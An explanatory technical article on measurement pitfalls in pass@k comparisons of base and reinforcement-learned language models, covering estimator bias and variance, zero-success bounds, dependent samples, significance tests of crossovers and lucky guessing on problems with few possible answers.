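# Measurement pitfalls in pass@k comparisons of base and reinforcement-learned language models

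## What pass@k measures and how it entered the dispute over reinforcement learning

Pass@k is the share of problems a language model solves when it gets k attempts at each one, on problems whose answers a computer can check. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the k responses is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. When k is in the hundreds it is closer to a search, since a model can fail on almost every attempt and still get full credit. Since 2025, researchers have used scores at large k as their main evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning ability or only makes their existing ability more dependable. Models often score higher at large k before reinforcement learning than after it, and many readers concluded that training had reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

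### Base models, verifiable rewards and the answer checker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes at every step. It can therefore answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. For a given problem and fixed sampling settings, the per-problem success rate p is the probability that a single response is correct. The dispute is about how reinforcement learning changes p across a set of problems.

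The base model is the language model before reinforcement learning. Usually it has only been pretrained on a large body of text, though in some studies it has also been trained to follow instructions or imitate a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains it on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. The model writes a group of responses to a problem, the checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and a weight update makes the rewarded responses more probable and the others less so.

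In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm in many of these experiments, the push on each response equals its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give this as the theoretical reason for thinking that RLVR can only bring out what pretraining put there: a solution that the model never samples can never earn a reward. (They themselves take the other side.)

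A model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. For math problems, the checker normally compares only the final answer with a reference answer. For programming problems, it runs the model's code against unit tests.

### The formula, and why two curves can cross

If one response is correct with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains. Averaging over the N problems of a benchmark gives

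pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k],

where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. At k = 1 the expression reduces to the plain average of the success rates. As k grows, any problem with p above zero moves towards full credit, however small its p, and a problem with p exactly zero stays at nothing.

Two models' pass@k ranking can reverse as k increases, even on a benchmark of only two problems. For example, the RL-trained model might succeed 90% of the time on the first problem and never on the second, while the base model succeeds 10% of the time on each.

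| k | RL-trained model (0.9 and 0) | Base model (0.1 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 99.5% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer. But its pass@k levels off at 50% almost immediately, and the base model leads from k = 7. The value of k above which the base model is ahead is called the crossover.

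In this example, training removed the model's ability to solve the second problem, since its success rate there fell to zero. The curves would still cross if the trained model kept a 1% success rate on that problem. The base model would take the lead at k = 8 and be 33 points ahead at k = 30, but by k = 500 the two scores would be within half a point of each other, near 100%, because both models can solve both problems. A tester who stopped at k = 30 would see a large gap in favour of the base model in either case, and could not tell from the averages alone whether the trained model had lost the ability to solve the second problem or just solved it less often.

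The crossing occurs because k changes how much each problem counts. At k = 1, a one-point gain in success rate is worth the same on an easy problem as on a hard one. At k = 128, raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 90% adds nothing detectable, since the model was already almost certain to solve it within 128 tries. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 11 points on that problem (from 12% to 23%). A comparison at large k therefore depends almost entirely on problems that the models rarely solve, and two models can differ on those problems by amounts too small to notice in ordinary accuracy.

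### The experiments of Yue and colleagues

Researchers had seen such crossings before 2025. The 2024 DeepSeek-Math paper reports one for a single instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues claimed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the pattern was general, based on comparisons of base and RL-trained models across several model families and three kinds of task.

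AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used reinforcement learning to find a move that no human had taught it, the famous 37th move of one of its matches. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached an "AlphaGo moment", or whether RLVR only picked out reasoning that the base model could already produce. Average accuracy goes up in either case, so it cannot distinguish them. Yue and colleagues therefore used pass@k, counting a problem as within a model's potential scope if the model solves it at least once in k samples. If training widened that scope, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model when k is large.

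For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models alongside RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to a 30-problem competition for strong secondary-school students (AIME24). They drew up to 128 samples per problem on the larger sets and up to 1,024 on the small, hard ones. For programming, they used a Qwen2.5 model with a million-token context and its RL-trained descendant. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so it is a base model only in a looser sense. For visual reasoning, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision model on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on two benchmarks after removing the multiple-choice questions.

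The pattern was similar in all three. Trained models led at k = 1, but the gap narrowed as k grew, and base models matched or overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored roughly 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, with 1,024 samples per problem, the 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version both solved 19 of the 30 problems. The base model alone solved another 4, the trained model alone solved none, and neither solved the remaining 7. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the base model alone solved 3.6% and the trained model alone 1.0%. A histogram of success rates on Minerva shows the same pattern as the two-problem example: after training, more problems sit near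 100%, fewer sit at 10% or 20%, and more sit at zero. Wang and colleagues also interpret the crossover as a polarisation of success rates, in which the model becomes nearly certain to solve some problems and can no longer solve others.

Another experiment tracked one model through GRPO training. By step 450, pass@1 on the training problems had risen from the base model's 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. The case for a shrinking boundary rests on this 2.9-point drop, which is much smaller than the 32.6-point gain in pass@1.

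The results in the same paper's appendix are also more mixed than its headline claim. On MATH500 at k = 256, the base model scored 96.2%, and the models trained with six different RL algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection, three of the six scored a few tenths of a point above the base model and three scored below it. The base model may still overtake the higher-scoring RL models at some larger k. But a one-point difference on MATH500 amounts to five problems, which is weak evidence either way.

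Yue and colleagues argued that the trained model's reasoning, like its scores, showed nothing new. To support this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME24 problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of its range on its own responses, meaning that it assigned them relatively high probability. Two problems are a small sample, though, and because perplexity is averaged over tokens, it can stay low for a long response even if one decisive step was very improbable.

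They also ran a smaller test on Magistral-Medium, a model nearer the frontier at the time, which Mistral had trained from an existing model by reinforcement learning alone. At k = 1, it solved about 7 more AIME24 problems than the model it started from, but the advantage narrowed steadily as k grew. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, stayed clearly above its base model at every k tested.

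### What they concluded, and how others took it

Yue and colleagues conclude that a base model can also solve almost all the problems that its trained version solves, and that the trained model often covers fewer problems in total. They also conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution, so RLVR as currently practised makes sampling more efficient without adding reasoning ability.

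This is a strong claim about current methods, but critics sometimes attack a stronger one. On the paper's project page, Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to explore a model's limits, not its practical usefulness. They deny having claimed that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they leave open that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. They also call RLVR useful in practice, because drawing one answer is more practical than drawing 256. Yet they write on the same page that if the base model cannot solve a problem, "the RL-trained model still can't either", and this unqualified version is the one that spread. By the time the paper was named a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS (2025), the machine-learning conference where it appeared, a finding about scores at large k had become a claim about what models can do. The selection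 committee summarised it by writing that under RLVR "the broader solution space shrinks".

Evidence on the other side comes from tasks built for the purpose. Wang and colleagues invented problems in four artificial algebraic systems, trained models by RLVR only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Most of their starting models were instruction-tuned. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate in that group was about 60%. Their explanation is that the success rates of individual steps multiply, so making each step more reliable can greatly raise the success rate on a chain without adding any new single skill. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it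 gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the chain about 17% of the time.

Whether this contradicts Yue and colleagues depends a good deal on k. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.24%, 128 samples will contain no success about 73% of the time, and the problem would then count as beyond the model. With 1,024 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, so the problem would usually count as one the model could already solve. The two camps could therefore agree on the success rate and still disagree about whether the model can solve the problem.

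### From a crossover to lost ability

The pass@k curves themselves are not in much doubt, but the inference from "the base model scores higher at large k" to "training shrank what the model can solve" needs defending. It depends on six premises. If any of them is false, the inference fails, although that alone would not show that training had added anything.

1. The estimate is accurate. Nobody observes p. Testers count successes in a finite number of samples and put the counts into an estimator, and problems with tiny success rates, which matter most at large k, are the ones on which the counts are least informative.

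2. A hit is not luck. With a thousand tries, a model may guess an answer that it could not work out. Yue and colleagues concede that pass@1024 can be noisy on AIME, where every answer is an integer from a limited range.

3. A right answer implies right reasoning. A checker that reads only the final answer gives credit to faulty working that happens to end in the right place, which is why Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions by hand.

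4. The sampling settings are fair. Base and trained models respond differently to temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, and although Yue and colleagues tried several values, their main comparison uses a single one for both.

5. The benchmark can show the difference. A base model that scores 96.2% on 500 problems leaves 19 on which a trained model could show new ability.

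6. One success is what ability means. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron reported that their RL-trained model had solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model, itself a distilled one, failed in 64 samples. Yue and colleagues went on sampling the starting model. It solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120, and they took this as a sign of its untapped potential. Someone else could look at one success in 5,120 and say that the model cannot do the problem.

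The sections that follow take the premises in this order.

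## The unbiased estimator and what it does not guarantee

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw k responses per problem and report the share of problems with at least one correct response. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warned in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this can be very noisy. They instead drew a larger number of responses per problem, n, and estimated pass@k from n and the number of correct responses, c. They tested their programming model, Codex, on HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 programming problems, with n = 200 and k up to 100. Yue and colleagues use the same estimator.

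### How the estimator works

Imagine putting the n responses in a bag and taking out k at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible selections ("n choose k"), and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of wrong responses. The estimate is the chance of taking out at least one correct response:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k responses are wrong, every selection of k includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise describes the estimate as the probability that a random subset of k runs contains a success, given the total count.

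The estimator is unbiased, meaning that if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Because responses are independent, all k responses in any given selection fail with probability (1 − p)^k. There are C(n, k) possible selections, so the expected number of all-wrong selections is C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k. The actual number in any experiment is C(n − c, k). Dividing that number by C(n, k) gives a fraction whose expected value is (1 − p)^k, so one minus the fraction has an expected value equal to the true pass@k. Averaging these estimates over problems gives an unbiased estimate for the whole benchmark.

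The binomial coefficients get very large (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58), and a computer that divides one by another can lose precision or overflow. Most of the factors cancel, however, which leaves a product of c terms between 0 and 1:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n).

Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies these terms one by one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the terms are 1 − 5/9 and 1 − 5/10. Their product is 0.222, so the estimate is 0.778.

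Substituting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is 0.672 for the same counts. This is equivalent to drawing k responses with replacement, so the same wrong response can be drawn more than once. The estimate is biased low because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so the estimate overstates the chance of failure on average. If the true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672. The substitution estimate equals this value when c = 2, but c varies between experiments, and the estimate averages only 0.594 over all possible counts. The unbiased estimator is too high when c = 2, but it averages 0.672 over all possible counts.

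This bias would not affect two models equally. When k = n and both are large, a problem with a success rate of 1/n has a true pass@k of 0.63, but the shortcut averages 0.47. On a problem that the model usually solves, the shortcut is almost exact. Using it would therefore underestimate pass@k more for the model with more problems that it rarely solves, which is usually the base model. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on an RLVR method, gives both formulas and rejects the shortcut for its "excessive variance", but in this example the shortcut varies less than the unbiased estimator. The shortcut's main fault is its bias, which, unlike variance, does not shrink as a benchmark gets larger.

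### At k = n, each problem counts as 0 or 1

The estimator reduces variance only when n is larger than k. When n = k, the only possible selection is the full set of responses, so the estimate is 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues wanted to improve on this simple method. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the estimator doesn't reduce variance at that k, where the base model's lead matters most to their argument.

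With n = 1,024 responses and k = n, one correct response gives a problem a full score. If the problem's true success rate p is 1/1,024, its true pass@1024 is 0.63, and 37% of repeat experiments would score it zero. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive the variance of the estimate for a single problem as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. In this example, the same responses give a standard deviation of 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 1,024.

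Drawing 2k responses instead of k makes the pass@k estimate much less noisy. Chen and colleagues show a HumanEval problem with a success rate of 0.005, which gives a true pass@100 of 0.39. With 100 responses, the estimate is either 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.49. With 200 responses, one success gives an estimate of 0.50 and two give 0.75, and the standard deviation falls to 0.32.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on another kind of language model, works out how large this error could be if every problem had the success rate that makes its estimate most uncertain. It puts the 95% margin of error at ±1.4 to ±2.0 points on MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems, and recommends drawing between 2k and 4k responses per problem. *QuestA* also sets n to at least 2k. The same calculation for large k and other benchmark sizes gives these margins, in percentage points,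 for one model's score:

| Responses per problem | 30 problems | 500 problems | 821 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | ±17.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.4 |
| n = 2k | ±11.6 | ±2.8 | ±2.2 |
| n = 4k | ±7.9 | ±1.9 | ±1.5 |

Real errors are smaller, because a problem that a model nearly always or never solves adds almost no noise. They can still be large on a 30-problem competition. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports pass@8 from eight responses per problem under three random seeds. With the model and settings unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7% on AIME 2026, or 16, 17 and 20 problems out of 30. The seed with the highest pass@8 had the lowest average accuracy, 33.3% against 35.0% and 35.8%. On HMMT25, another competition set, the model's pass@8 ranged from 33.3% to 50.0%.

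### Beyond n, only a model of the data can help

No unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is greater than the number of responses, n. An estimator assigns a value to each possible outcome of those responses. The probability of each outcome is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the estimator's expected value is also a polynomial of degree at most n. But the true pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p.

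When k exceeds n, some testers count the missing responses as failures, as Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) do in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. The pass@k curve is then flat beyond n, which understates the score of any model that would have solved more problems with more responses.

Kazdan and colleagues instead extrapolate pass@k by assuming that the success rates p across a benchmark's problems follow a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. They also always give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because at large k a problem with a 25% success rate has almost the same pass@k as one with a 75% success rate.

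They tested this on existing data with 10,000 attempts per problem, on 100 to 200 problems from each of three sets (competition programming, mathematics, and harmful requests that a safe model should refuse). Given only a small part of the data, their method came closest to predicting the scores from the full set. The common alternative, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

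The method is useful for forecasting, but it can't settle whether training has made some problems unsolvable. A beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so each model's predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues state that they assume every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. They add that, even with unlimited data, the prediction can miss the true value if the beta distribution is the wrong shape. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared predictions from a more flexible model, fitted to 256 responses per problem, with direct measurements up to k = 4,096. The predictions were accurate near k = 256, but scores at much larger k depend on success rates far below 1/256, about which 256 responses carry little information.

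### What zero successes can show

An unbiased estimator correctly scores a problem with no correct response in n attempts as 0 at every k up to n, but this score does not show that the model cannot solve the problem. If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p consistent with the data at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%. Since pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a problem with that success rate has a true pass@n of 95%.

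This figure is the same for every n. Drawing more responses lowers the upper limit on p, which is roughly 3/n (4.6% after 64 failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.29% after 1,024), but it also makes pass@n easier to achieve. In the AceReason-Nemotron dispute, the starting model failed each of the four AIME24 problems 64 times and later solved all four. So "unsolved" in a table of results means only that the model didn't solve the problem in n attempts.

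Several unsolved problems together give a tighter limit than one does. If four problems had the same success rate and a model failed all 1,024 attempts at each, the upper limit on their shared pass@1024 would be 53% at the same level of confidence. Even this limit is too low if someone picked the four because the model had failed them, as happens when a paper lists the problems that only the base model solved.

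Bayesian methods give a range of plausible success rates instead of a single estimate. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before any testing. They update it with the observed counts, combine the results across questions, and report the average success rate with a credible interval (a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior). They declare no winner if two models' intervals overlap. They compared eleven models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per question. On one competition, their rankings settled after about 27 attempts on average, compared with 48.5 for pass@k at small k. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the pass@k rankings often didn't settle at all.

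This is a good argument for intervals but a weaker one for replacing pass@k. They treat the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as correct, and with a uniform prior their method always ranks models by average accuracy, so it would be surprising if pass@k reached that ranking faster. Average accuracy also cannot show a crossover, so anyone who replaces pass@k with it no longer measures coverage.

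Under the same uniform prior, the expected pass@1024 is 0.50 after 1,024 failures and 0.75 after one success and 1,023 failures. The unbiased estimator gives 0 and 1. Neither pair is simply right, because a thousand attempts at one problem cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.05%. With so little information in the data, the expected value depends heavily on the prior.

### When the attempts are not independent

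The proof multiplies k failure probabilities together, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. They are independent in ordinary repeated sampling, because the model starts afresh each time with the same prompt and settings. They may not be independent if the sampling method reuses work from earlier attempts.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues use the standard estimator for their search method, PlanSearch, but note that it requires a binomial number of successes and that programs from PlanSearch may not be independent. PlanSearch prompts a model for observations about a programming problem, combines them to produce further observations, and turns each combination into a plan and then a program. Another of their experiments suggests why the programs may not be independent, since programs that share an idea tend to succeed or fail together. They had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches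 for each of 75 problems and sampled 25 programs per sketch. The share of correct programs for a given sketch tended towards either 0% or 100%.

In an extreme case, a method might pick one idea that is right 10% of the time and write 100 programs from it, all correct or all wrong. The estimated pass@10 would be 100% in a tenth of experiments and 0% in the rest, averaging 10%. With ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. The 95% bound from the previous section fails too, since 100 failures would be evidence about only one idea. Kazdan and colleagues exclude history-dependent methods, such as repairing code after seeing an error message, for the same reason.

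*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which implementations count each unit test run on a single program as an attempt and set n to the number of tests. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither program works. Yue and colleagues avoid both errors in their comparisons of base and RL-trained models because they draw separate responses under fixed settings and check each one.

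### Noise from sampling and noise from the choice of problems

Drawing more samples can make a score arbitrarily precise for a particular set of problems, but it can't show whether the result would hold for another set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of uncertainty with a standard identity: total variance = data variance + prediction variance. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different responses to the same question. Data variance comes from testing one set of questions out of many that would have served equally well.

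Prediction noise and the error from the choice of problems are both large on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 points, with AIME24 among the noisiest benchmarks. Averaging over many responses reduces this prediction noise. But even with no prediction noise, if a model could solve exactly 70% of all AIME-like problems within the sampling budget, its score on 30 randomly chosen problems would have a standard error of 8.4 points. This error would be irrelevant to a claim about only those 30 problems, but it matters for Yue and colleagues' claim about reasoning capacity.

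Comparing the two models problem by problem removes much of the data noise, since a hard problem is usually hard for both. Wang gives the example of two models that score near 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions. If their scores are treated as independent, they must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A paired comparison lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many responses lowers it to 2 to 4. At k = n, only pairing can reduce the noise in pass@k, because all n responses to a problem are combined into a single 0 or 1.

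### The solved sets

The AIME24 comparison by Yue and colleagues is already in paired form. The trained model missed four of the 23 problems the base model solved, and solved none that the base model missed. A sign test excludes the 26 problems on which the models agree and computes the probability that a fair coin would split the other four at least as unevenly. Four heads in a row has probability 1/16, and four tails would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.125.

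This result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and no result with only four disagreements could be. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and with exactly six they must all be on the same side. A version of the test that uses the normal approximation would give 0.046, but that approximation is unreliable for such small counts. The result leans towards the base model but is compatible with chance, even before considering whether some of the 23 solutions were lucky guesses.

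A similar comparison for programming covers problems 400 to 450 of LiveCodeBench. The instruction-tuned starting model solved four problems that the trained model did not, and the trained model solved one that the starting model did not, for a p-value of 0.375. The MATH500 results are much stronger evidence. The percentages imply that the base model solved 18 problems that the trained model missed, while the trained model solved 5 that the base model missed, and the sign test gives p = 0.011. The base model therefore probably had higher coverage on MATH500 at that sampling budget, though the trained model may still solve some of the 18 occasionally.

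### The Omni-MATH tables

Two other tables in the same paper report scores on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems. The first compares six training algorithms, and the second shows the GRPO model's scores as training continues.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
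| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The comparison of algorithms doesn't show a general loss of coverage at k = 256. Scores differ from the base model's by −2.1 to +0.6 points, and even the largest difference, about 17 problems, is within the noise of an unpaired comparison. It could be significant in a paired test, but only if fewer than about 75 problems were solved by exactly one of the two models, and the table doesn't report that number.

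The drop after 450 steps is harder to dismiss as chance. It is 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, and would be significant even in an unpaired test (p of about 0.03). A paired test would give a much smaller p-value with any realistic overlap in the problems the two models solve. The decline is also steady, from 68.3 to 66.6 to 63.9, with smaller declines on the training problems and on MATH500.

The GRPO row in the table of algorithms has the same scores as the 150-step checkpoint on all three benchmarks, so it appears to be the same model. If so, the comparison of algorithms tested GRPO early in training, which may explain why the two tables seem to disagree. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones, and held-out pass@256 fell by 4.4, which looks like overfitting. These results are good evidence that this training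 run lowered coverage at k = 256 when continued long enough. They are weaker evidence about RLVR in general, because all three checkpoints come from one run of one algorithm on 2,000 training problems.

### Testing a whole curve

The tests so far compare two models at one value of k. A crossover involves at least two values of k, with the trained model ahead at the smaller one and behind at the larger. Ordinary error bars at each point aren't enough to establish this. The estimates for different k come from the same responses, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and on a curve with hundreds of points there are many chances to find a misleading one.

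Yang estimates the difference between the two curves directly. For each problem and each k, he subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages over problems. To measure the uncertainty, he gives each problem a random weight, the same at every k, recomputes the difference curve, and records its largest deviation from the original in standard errors. He repeats this many times to find how wide a band must be to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. He accepts a crossover only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

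Yang tested nine public RL-trained models against their starting models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as primary evidence. Only one model met the criterion, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing nine models. For two of the others, DeepScaleR and ProRL, the curves visibly crossed at k = 27 and k = 56, but the band did not exclude zero on both sides. A model that fails the test may still have a crossover, since 1,000 problems may be too few to detect a small loss.

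Yang's larger experiments did find real crossovers. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL, each with 1.5 billion parameters, both passed the test for a crossover. DeepScaleR first fell behind its starting model somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no supported loss up to k = 128. Yang then trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and measured them directly on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 responses each. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. These results are much better evidence than a visible crossing on 30 problems, and they rule out noise as a general explanation of the crossover.

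Yang also finds that adding problems increases the power of such a test far more than sampling more responses to the same problems. More responses reduce only the sampling noise, while more problems also reduce the data noise. A comparison at k = 1,024 still requires at least 1,024 responses to every problem, and preferably two to four times as many. The computation this takes helps explain why papers so often report the largest values of k on the smallest benchmarks.

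## Lucky guessing when a problem has few possible answers

Better statistics cannot separate a lucky guess from a solution. If a model has no method for solving a problem but still writes the right number once in a thousand attempts, its success rate on that problem is 0.1%, and an accurate estimate will include that luck. The same luck would recur whenever the experiment was repeated, so Yang's tests for noise cannot rule it out. How much luck adds to a score depends on how many answers are possible and how the model spreads its guesses over them.

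### The chance baseline

Suppose that a share g of a model's responses to a problem end in a guess, and that a guess is right with probability q. Each response then has probability g·q of being a lucky hit. The chance of at least one lucky hit in k independent responses is the chance baseline:

chance baseline = 1 − (1 − g·q)^k.

If every response is a guess (g = 1) and all possible answers are equally likely, the baseline is as follows.

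| Possible answers | q | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 (a day in June) | 3.3% | 24% | 66% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 23% | 64% |

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that printed 1,024 random numbers in that range for each problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, the RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model also solved 19 of the AIME24 problems, and the base model solved 23.

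A model that guesses only some of the time can get the same benefit. If it guesses in one response out of ten (g = 0.1) and chooses among 100 plausible values that include the right one (q = 0.01), then g·q is again 0.001 and the baseline at k = 1,024 is 64%.

These figures are a yardstick and not an estimate of how often models get lucky, because models do not guess uniformly.

### How models guess

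GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions normally have four options, so uniform guessing would give a pass@32 of 99.99%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 scores between 50% and 78% for four models before RL training, two of them instruction-tuned. If the questions were in the usual format, the models must have kept choosing the same wrong options on many of them, or failed to choose an option at all. A model that picked one letter at random for each question and gave it in every sample would score about 25% at every k.

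Answers to open-ended questions cluster too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) examines 256 responses to each of 500 problems and reports a median of only about 13 distinct answers per problem, using a count that gives little weight to rare answers. The correct answer appeared at least once for nearly 90% of problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. When the correct answer appeared but was not the most common, it could have come from a rare genuine solution or a lucky guess.

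Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with many samples. 1,024 uniform guesses at an AIME answer would include about 641 distinct values, which is why the baseline is 64%. If a model's 50 answers were chosen at random from the 1,000 possible ones, they would include the right answer 5% of the time, or an average of 1.5 problems on a 30-problem exam.

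That calculation could be too low for two reasons. First, the questions came from training sets that include many easier problems, and harder ones may produce more varied answers. Second, a model's wrong answers are not random. A response that misses one case in a counting problem will often end near the right number, and a second mistake may cancel the first.

For the same average q, however, the chance baseline is lower when q varies across problems. Suppose q averages 0.001 across a benchmark because it is 0.01 on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest. If every response is a guess, the chance baseline at k = 1,024 is 10%, compared with 64% if q were 0.001 on every problem.

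Drawing more responses per problem makes a rare lucky guess more likely to count as a solution. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 responses per problem on AIME24, enough for a uniform guesser to solve each problem with probability 99.97%. Their starting model, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28 of the 30 problems, and its RL-trained version, ProRL, solved 25. Both scores are below what uniform guessing would be expected to achieve, which again suggests that the models' guesses were far from uniform. But a faulty method that reaches the right number in only one of every 2,700 responses, on average, would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once in 8,192. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that at large sampling budgets, even infrequent false acceptances can change which problems count as solved.

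### Whether training narrows the guesses

Lucky guessing can produce a crossover only if it helps the base model more than the RL-trained one. This might happen if the base model's wrong answers are more varied, because a thousand attempts would then include more distinct guesses than a thousand attempts by an RL-trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer.

A small difference in how often two models guess correctly could produce a large gap in pass@k when k is large. Suppose that neither model can work out ten of the 30 problems on an exam, and that on those ten the base model guesses the right answer in 0.1% of its responses and the trained model in 0.02%. At k = 1 the difference is far too small to notice. At k = 1,024 the base model gets an average of 6.4 of the ten right and the trained model 1.9, a gap of 15 percentage points on the whole exam.

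Several groups have measured how varied a model's answers are before and after training, usually by their entropy, which is zero when all responses agree and rises as they spread over more answers. Wu and colleagues took 32 responses per question on several mathematics benchmarks. The average entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 in ProRL's starting model to 0.66 in ProRL, and from 1.61 to 0.61 for another RL-trained model, DAPO-32B. Both trained models' next-token predictions were less certain than those of their starting models, so more varied wording doesn't imply more varied answers.

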